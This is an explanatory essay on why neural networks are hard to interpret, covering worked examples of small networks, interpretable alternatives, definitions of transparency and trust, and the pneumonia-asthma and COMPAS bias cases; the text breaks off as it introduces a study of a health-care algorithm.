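# Why neural networks are hard to interpret, and what interpretability costs in performance

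## How a neural network computes, and why it is called a black box

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into one or more others through a long series of multiplications and additions. The list might hold the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, and the output might be the probability of a tumour. Other networks recognise speech, translate text and run chatbots. The rule that leads from the X-ray to the probability comes from an automatic procedure called training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to known answers, but it doesn't show what those numbers are for.

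A neural network is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Interpretability researchers look for ways to follow that computation, or for simpler models that people can read directly. This matters in practice because hospitals, banks and courts act on models' predictions. Many engineers believe that a model simple enough to read must predict less well, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this a myth.

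### A network small enough to check by hand

The word "neural" comes from early work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described a simplified brain cell as a computing element in 1943. Modern networks no longer draw on biology, as Jurafsky and Martin note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024). A network consists of small computing units, which researchers still call neurons. Each unit multiplies several input numbers by weights, then adds the products and another number, called the bias. It passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. The result is a single number called the unit's activation.

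Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 produce a total of 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns that total into 0.70. A more common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

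Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Without a nonlinear step in the units, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Some very simple tasks need a hidden layer. One is to take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0, and when both are 1, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. But it must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. No values of w1, w2 and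 b can satisfy both inequalities.

Two hidden units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin take the following solution from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

| x1 | x2 | h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) | h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is right in all four rows, yet neither hidden unit represents "exactly one". The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, so it is highest in the bottom row, where the answer is 0. The unit h2 is above zero only when both inputs are on. The network gets "exactly one" by combining the two units, using h2 to cancel the count from h1 when both inputs are on. The nonlinear step is essential here too. Without the max in both hidden units, the output would be 2 − x1 − x2, which is 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are off.

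A different network gives the same four outputs. Let h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. The first hidden unit now represents "x1 without x2" and the second represents "x2 without x1". Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart, even though the hidden units are easier to interpret in this one. Large networks are harder to interpret because some of their units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated things.

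### Training, and what happens at scale

The counting network has nine adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases), and a person can choose them by hand. For a real task, nobody knows the right numbers in advance, so developers start with small random weights, feed in an example whose answer they know, and measure the error with a formula called the loss. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next example.

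As an example of one such correction, suppose the correct answer for the unit above, which gave 0.70, was 1. The loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.35. For a single sigmoid unit, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the output minus the correct answer, times the input on that weight. For the first weight this is (0.70 − 1) × 0.5, or about −0.15. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Subtracting each slope from its weight or bias gives weights of about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and a bias of 0.80. The same inputs now give 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.23.

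In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, works backward from the loss and uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight. Training adjusts each weight to lower the loss, regardless of what the units mean, so it does not favor a network whose units can be named over one that works by counting and canceling.

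Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained by the same kind of process. Given a stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. During training it does this across a very large body of text, and after each poor guess the program adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) say these models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of parameters (weights and biases). The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, which is 45 billion times as many as the counting network. Reading them aloud at one per second, without stopping, would take nearly 13,000 years. The model's units are arranged in a more elaborate structure, called a transformer, but most of its computation still consists of weighted sums followed by simple nonlinear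 functions.

### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin applies the term "black box" both to a function too complicated for any human to understand and to a function that its owner keeps proprietary. The two kinds need different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is secret. Its owner could fix that by publishing the formula, but outsiders might still find it hard to follow because it uses more than 130 factors.

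Llama 3.1, by contrast, is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes every parameter and anyone with enough hardware can run it. None of its calculation is secret, but it is still hard to follow. Many other language models are closed. Their owners let people use them only through a website or a programming interface, so to outsiders the calculation is secret as well as complex.

Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity, because people who cannot read code cannot check it, even when it is public. Education can fix this, but not the opacity that comes from complexity, which affects a network's builders as much as anyone else. Developers can read every number in their model and record every activation on the way to an answer, and still not know why the model gave that answer. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial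 Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce particular outputs for a given input.

The full list of multiplications determines the network's output, but an explanation of why the network produced that output has to be shorter than the list. A reader can give a short explanation for the counting network because the inputs have plain meanings, the task is known in advance and there are only two hidden units to compare. Without those three advantages, the reader still has the exact list but no short explanation.

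Opacity also depends on who is looking and when. The philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to how it yields knowledge. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies this definition to machine learning. By this standard, the counting network is opaque to someone who has just received its nine numbers, but no longer opaque after a few minutes' work. Research could in principle remove the opacity of larger networks too. But the standard is demanding, because a doctor or a judge usually needs to know far less than everything relevant to question a prediction.

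### The models that networks compete with

Models that people can understand are much older than the current interest in interpreting neural networks. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the field's roots to regression, which fits weighted sums to data and is more than 200 years old, and to rule-based machine learning from the 1960s. There is no single test of whether a model is interpretable. Another survey with the same title, by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand. These constraints vary with the field in which the model is used.

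Logistic regression is equivalent to a neural network with a single sigmoid unit. Each input has one weight, and raising that input by one always adds that weight to the sum passed to the sigmoid, whatever the other inputs are.

A scorecard, or scoring system, is a weighted sum with few inputs and whole-number weights. A hypothetical scorecard for stroke risk might add two points for an earlier stroke and one for heart failure. The doctor then looks up the risk for the total. Doctors and court officials can memorise a scorecard like this.

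A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input, each depending on the result of the one before, and each path ends in a prediction. It can easily compute whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true by testing x1 and then x2.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight in a regression with a curve. The predicted risk can then rise with age, level off and fall again, and a reader can inspect the age curve on its own. Because the model only adds curves, it cannot compute "exactly one of the two" unless its designer includes a term for the pair of inputs. The proof is the same as for a single unit.

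Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, often hundreds, and each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. A person could read any one of these trees, but their sum is hard to follow, so boosted trees usually count as a black box alongside neural networks.

These readable models suit tabular data, where each column, such as age or the number of past strokes, means something by itself. They are less suited to images, sound and text. A single pixel, for example, means almost nothing by itself, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels.

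### How to measure performance

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It is misleading when one outcome is rare. If five patients in a hundred will have a stroke, a model that predicts "no stroke" for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of those five.

Researchers therefore often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients who fell ill scored 0.9 and 0.4, and two who stayed well scored 0.6 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four pairs of ill and healthy patients correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Adding a third healthy patient, an obvious case with a score of 0.01, raises the AUC to 0.83 because five of the six pairs are now correct, but the model is no better at telling the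 difficult patients apart. Rudin and colleagues describe a real example from fertility medicine, where many obvious cases had inflated a reported AUC.

Training loss measures error on the same examples used to set the weights, so it can be low even when the model does badly on new ones. Accuracy can show the same gap. On a classic benchmark dataset, a decision tree with nine endpoints correctly classified 81% of its training examples but 73% of the examples held back for testing. Comparisons between models should therefore use results on held-back examples.

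### Understanding a model and explaining it afterwards

Transparency means understanding how the model itself works. A doctor with a scorecard can add up the points and get the model's answer, a property researchers call simulatability. A post-hoc explanation comes after the output and is separate from the calculation that produced it. In the most common form Rudin describes, the explanation is a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's predictions.

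Rudin argues that an explanation that approximates a black box with a simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if the simple model matched the original in every respect, nobody would need the original. The simple model gives a definite prediction in every case, so one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10%, rather than merely leaving out details. Someone who reads only the explanation cannot tell which cases those are.

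An explanation is faithful only if it matches what the model actually computed, and matching every output does not establish that. For example, the rule "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1" predicts every output of the counting network but wrongly describes its hidden units.

Other post-hoc methods describe only part of the calculation. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that a network used for its output. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who tells a client that the price depends on the roof and the backyard, but does not explain how. Such a map can still help a decision-maker, because a radiologist who sees the highlighted part of a scan knows where to look again. Researchers call this kind of help, beyond the prediction itself, informativeness.

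## What interpretability is wanted for and how it is judged

Computing accuracy or AUC requires only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so it is as easy for a neural network as for a scorecard. Anyone who wants an explanation as well as a good score must therefore want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, builds on this inference to argue that people demand interpretability when a model's training objective does not match the real consequences of using it.

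People rely on interpretation for goals they cannot express as a formula. In one of Lipton's examples, an employer wants hiring software that picks productive staff and treats applicants ethically and legally. Productivity can go into the loss as a number, but nobody knows how to write a formula for ethics or legality. If somebody did, developers could add it to the loss and train on it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for interpretability to the same gap, which they call incompleteness. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be calculated, as with an estimate of a missile's position. A clinical program that aims only to control cholesterol, and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment, is incomplete, a flaw that does not show up in its error rate. On this view, some systems, such as those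 for postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because either mistakes do little harm or long use has already shown that the system works.

### What people hope to learn from a model

Some people interpret models to find causes, but training only finds associations. A later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* illustrates the danger with a photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it could learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-back photos from the same collection. Looking inside the classifier might expose the mistake, but it could not establish a cause, because two things can occur together due to a third that nobody recorded. An association in a model, such as one between thalidomide and birth defects, gives scientists a hypothesis to test.

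Others want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change, which Lipton calls transferability. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, for example, would have become wrong as soon as hospitals acted on it. Credit scores have a related problem because borrowers can manipulate them. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. A borrower can raise their score by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before, which improves the debt ratio, one of the inputs, but makes them no more likely to repay. A readable formula lets the lender see this weakness but also shows borrowers what to manipulate.

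Interpretability is also wanted for fairness, because a high AUC gives little assurance that a tool like COMPAS does not discriminate by race. Lipton adds that people must be able to contest decisions about themselves, so an explanation has to make claims they can check, and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. For example, a rejected borrower can check the statement "your record shows three late payments", but not "your overall profile was weak".

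Many papers give trust as the reason for interpretability, and Lipton writes that the word could mean several things. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, a good enough test score provides it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might do nothing except produce that feeling. Trust can also mean confidence that a model will serve people's real aims when these differ from its training objective. A police department might trust a crime forecast to be accurate, but not to correct for racial bias in the arrest data or for the effect of sending more officers to the same neighborhoods.

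Lipton's remaining sense is willingness to hand over control, and here it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose two models each misread five X-rays in a hundred. One fails only on scans that radiologists misread too, so a hospital loses nothing by relying on it. The other fails only on scans that any radiologist would read correctly, so the hospital should keep a radiologist checking its results. The hospital can tell the models apart by comparing their errors with the radiologists' errors, without looking inside either model.

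### Simulatability

Lipton's strictest standard of transparency is that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, a person must be able to work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time.

A scorecard with ten items takes about ten additions, or ten seconds at one addition per second. The middle size of Llama 3.1, a language model, has 70 billion weights. For each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or roughly 140 billion per token, which would take about 4,400 years at one operation per second.

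Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but because human abilities are limited, people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. The gap between the scorecard and the language model is ten orders of magnitude, so the language model fails however "reasonable" is interpreted.

Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of one calculation. A large model may need only a short calculation for each prediction. For example, a decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests can contain just over a million tests, but any one patient passes through only 20 of them. A doctor could work out the prediction for that patient in a few minutes without knowing how the tree treats patients in general. Following those 20 tests is enough to check one decision, but finding out whether the tree ever treats two groups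 differently requires understanding the whole tree.

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that it is useful for a person to repeat a model's sums, even though a computer does them faster and more reliably, because people can think about the model in a wider context than its data. For example, someone who understands a scorecard can imagine an unusual patient, see that the total would be absurd and report the problem before any such patient arrives.

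### Informativeness

Models often advise a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with their own, even if the choice is good. But if the adviser adds that the conference favors papers with large experiments, a student who knows that the experiments in this paper are small has a reason to go elsewhere. The explanation helps the student even though it reveals nothing about how the adviser's brain produced the answer.

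A diagnostic network can similarly help a doctor by showing past cases that resemble the new one. To find them, a program records the activations in a hidden layer for every past case and picks the cases whose activations are closest to the new patient's. The doctor can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant, even though the network's billions of multiplications remain as hard to understand as before.

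A model can also be simulatable without being informative. A doctor can add up the points on a scorecard and learn only the total, without knowing why each item is worth that many points.

Chess is a harder test, because the best programs play better than any person. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters study concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles, with no verbal explanation. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it was hard to judge how completely.

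An explanation can be informative without matching the model's calculation, so a persuasive but false explanation can pass for a good one. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes the first model's strategy. Its descriptions may sound right but misstate why the first model made its moves. Lipton notes that people also give misleading explanations, as when college admissions officials attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

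### Parts and training procedures

Simulatability concerns the whole model, while decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. For example, a test in a decision tree might be "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a regression weight seems to measure how strongly an input is associated with the outcome.

Lipton warns that such weights can be fragile. The association between vaccination and flu, for instance, can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age. These invented figures show how:

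| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups. But older people catch flu more often and are vaccinated more often, so the vaccinated have a higher rate of flu overall. A regression would give vaccination a positive weight if it left out age and a negative weight if it included age. Both models are short enough to simulate by hand, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the first that the vaccine causes flu.

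Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and training could produce either of the two networks for "exactly one" in the previous section. The guarantee is useful to an engineer whose system retrains every night, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis.

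### Linear models against deep ones

Lipton rejects the general rule, often stated by engineers, that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, though he accepts it for algorithmic transparency. A linear model with 50,000 inputs is much harder for a person to simulate than the nine-number counting network, and so are long rule lists and deep trees.

A model's decomposability depends on its inputs. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as a series of heart-rate readings. To match their performance with a linear model, engineers often have to feed it elaborate combinations of readings, and a weight on such a combination means little to a doctor. Lipton cites an earlier study of clinical records in which linear models came close to recurrent networks, which process sequences, only when given such combinations. Linear models are therefore not always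 more interpretable than deep networks, but deep networks are still not decomposable, because their weights and hidden units lack plain meanings.

Lipton concludes that any claim of interpretability should state which definition it uses. Philosophers have since moved towards defining interpretability by the form of the model, an emerging consensus that Grote and Buchholz describe in *Shaking up the dogma*. They cite Tim Räz, who treats linear models and trees as separate paradigms. A linear model is interpretable because its formula is simple, and a tree because it divides the possible inputs into simple regions. Attaching an explanation to a model afterwards does not make it interpretable on either account.

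Strict transparency may also conflict with AI's aim of matching or surpassing people at complex tasks. Lipton observes that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that did so, and warns that winning doctors' trust with transparent models could get in the way of better health care. A simulatable model can still beat a doctor's unaided judgment. A scorecard, for example, is easy to add up by hand, even though finding the best weights takes data from many patients. The conflict arises in tasks such as translation, for which nobody has found a short calculation that works. In physics, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America. Krenn finds this unacceptable, because the point of physics is to understand, but thinks that other tools might break such solutions into manageable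 pieces.

### Testing whether an explanation works

Researchers have often relied on what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three levels of testing instead.

The most demanding test is to have real users do their real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations while researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the model's explanations compared with ones written by people, which might help just as much. Such a test measures informativeness directly, but it is slow and expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reported that researchers in that field rarely ran one.

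A cheaper option is to give ordinary volunteers a simplified task. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Their success rate is a measure of simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better, but this measures only preference.

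The least expensive tests involve no people. Researchers choose a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and try to improve the model's score on it. The proxy is useful only if earlier experiments have shown that it helps people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the choice of proxies as an open problem. The best choice probably depends on the use, since a doctor at a bedside has little time to study an explanation, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days.

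### Does trust require interpretability?

Shen disagrees with the authorities he quotes, including the US standards agency NIST and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, that AI must be explainable before people can trust it. *Trust in AI* defines trust as an estimate of how likely a model is to fulfil a "contract", which specifies tasks, the kind of data and a standard of success. Because the contract covers only what the model does, someone who can run the model at will on any data can check whether it complies without seeing inside it. Shen also argues that seeing inside is not enough on many real problems, just as programmers may trust a very short program after reading it but test a long one.

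The conclusion follows easily from the definition of trust, so the dispute is about whether people can write the contract. Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people often cannot write one for aims such as fairness and safety. Shen replies that developers should work harder to define what they want instead of giving up.

Testing also takes a lot of data. Even 3,000 tests in a row without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand on cases like those tested. Shen acknowledges that developers of early medical models wrongly expected good results at one hospital to carry over to another, and that interpretability can reveal faults with little or no data. For example, researchers found that one image classifier relied on spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, so anyone can predict that it will fail on a picture of a jar of sauce without a spoon.

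The best-known argument for trusting black boxes comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) uses examples like this to argue that doctors can rely on an accurate model without knowing its mechanism. The comparison is fair only if the model has evidence comparable to a drug trial, which measures whether patients get better. A typical test of a diagnostic model measures whether its outputs match recorded diagnoses, so a high AUC alone does not meet the standard that doctors apply to drugs.

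The mathematician Terence Tao posed a more extreme case in October 2026. He asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-designed cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take it (Hullman, 2026, *Verification Is Not Knowledge*). That answers the question of the patient's choice well, but it does not settle whether scientists should be satisfied with a treatment they do not understand.

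AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and a large share of those checked against data are highly accurate. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Beisbart thinks it is fair to say that this record justifies believing that its next prediction is correct, or at least an excellent approximation. Beisbart treats it as a separate question whether people can claim knowledge on the basis of AI, rationally trust it or gain understanding from it, and notes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field.

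Some philosophers think a good track record is not enough. Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists' dependence on one another rests on trust between responsible agents. On this view, an AI system is not such an agent, so scientists can only rely on it, and they do so blindly because it is opaque. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that even very reliable opaque systems undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

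In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust require explanations, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds do not require explanations. The philosopher Ning Fan objects that opacity disqualifies a system from being trusted at all. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) considers Baron's case stronger than Fan does.

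Explanations might still contribute to trust without being required for it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as relying on something without monitoring it, which is close to Lipton's idea of handing over control. On this view, an explanation matters if it gives a doctor good grounds to check a system less often. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations lead people to check at the right times.

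Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people need to understand why a decision is correct more than they need to see how the algorithm works. A rejected borrower, for example, would want to hear about income and debts, not the network's weights. But a bank could give a sound financial reason for a refusal that its network had based on the borrower's postal code. To find that out, someone would have to test how the network's output changes with the postal code or examine its calculation.

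## Cases of bias and misplaced trust, and what the law requires

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients, because a third kind of model, simple enough to read, had exposed a dangerous pattern in the data.

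### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The readable model was a set of rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below the average. Without hospital care, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

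A test score could not have revealed this. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that predicted low risk for asthmatic patients was right about them. If anything, the pattern raised the model's AUC. The harm would have begun only when hospitals acted on the predictions.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a less accurate method had, but nobody found it inside the networks. They knew how to remove it, for example by leaving asthma out of the inputs and retraining, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know of. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight on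 asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also trained a version with terms for ten pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can inspect as a heat map. On held-back patients, the AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.854 for the GAM and 0.858 for the version with pairs. The version with pairs therefore recovered most of the neural networks' earlier lead on this dataset.

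The GAM had also learned the asthma pattern. Its graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers in the original study had not recognized either of these last two patterns, even though they had readable models. Another graph exposed a quirk in the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients because zero stood for any rate that was normal or had not been measured.

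Finding a suspicious curve is easier than knowing what to replace it with. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing GAMs by hand and applies it to a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.853. The researchers deleted the effect of asthma and called this a conservative edit, because asthma arguably should raise the predicted risk. The data cannot show by how much, because few of the asthmatic patients went without intensive care, and it would be unethical to withhold care to find out.

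### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

The pneumonia researchers caught the problem before a clinical trial, but the secret COMPAS formula was already in use across the US when the news organization ProPublica examined its errors in 2016. COMPAS is not a neural network. Its developer, Northpointe, describes it as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several questionnaire subscales. ProPublica could not read the formula, so it audited the outputs.

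ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
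|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a score above 4 | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a score of 4 or below | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value: share of people with a score above 4 who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Overall accuracy was similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants, but scores were more often too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score.

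Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because a high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. A judge therefore has no reason to treat a high score differently based on the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that the tool looks less fair from the defendants' perspective, especially for those it wrongly marks as future criminals.

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no tool could have met both sides' fairness criteria on this population. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people contain 50 and 40 future reoffenders. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, or 30 and 24 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so it flags 50 and 40 people in all. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group (40%) and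 16 of the 60 in the second (27%). The tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, but different false positive rates.

The general relation is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates. To derive it, start with the reoffenders whom the tool flags, who make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have different values of p and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR.

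The gap in false positive rates matters when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova shows that if every defendant with a high score gets the same extra sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve longer on average, by the extra sentence times the gap. At ProPublica's rates, an extra 12 months would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

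Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions for scores that state a probability. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should those who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The theorem applies to any way of producing the scores, including human judgment.

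Publishing the COMPAS formula or replacing it with a scorecard would therefore not have ended this dispute. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model that uses only the defendant's age, which is about as easy to read as a model can be, is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

ProPublica's dataset also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding still holds.

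### What secrecy concealed

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, with similar criminal records and the same later behavior. This claim is harder to check because it concerns how the formula works, and only Northpointe could see the formula.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's COMPAS score. Northpointe's documents describe a score that falls in a straight line with age, but the researchers found a curve. They plotted the scores and looked at the lowest ones at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. These fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 points a year after 50. Once the researchers subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. They concluded that ProPublica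 had gone wrong by assuming a straight line.

That conclusion is uncertain too. ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands instead of fitting a straight line, though bands that wide might also miss the curve. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the score, and they describe their curve as a conjecture that only the designers could verify. The two teams had the same public records but disagreed about whether race affects the score, and anyone with the formula could have tested their claims directly.

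Secrecy also makes it hard to correct mistakes about individuals. A clerk can mistype any of the many questionnaire answers behind a COMPAS score. Rudin and colleagues found many defendants with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were errors. In documented cases, people received a wrong score because of a wrong criminal record and had no way to correct it after the decision. Transparent tools can also contain errors, and an error in at least one scoring system led to the release of someone who then committed a murder while on bail. But errors are easier to spot when a score is the sum of a few numbers, and short rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

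### A health algorithm with the wrong target

US hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

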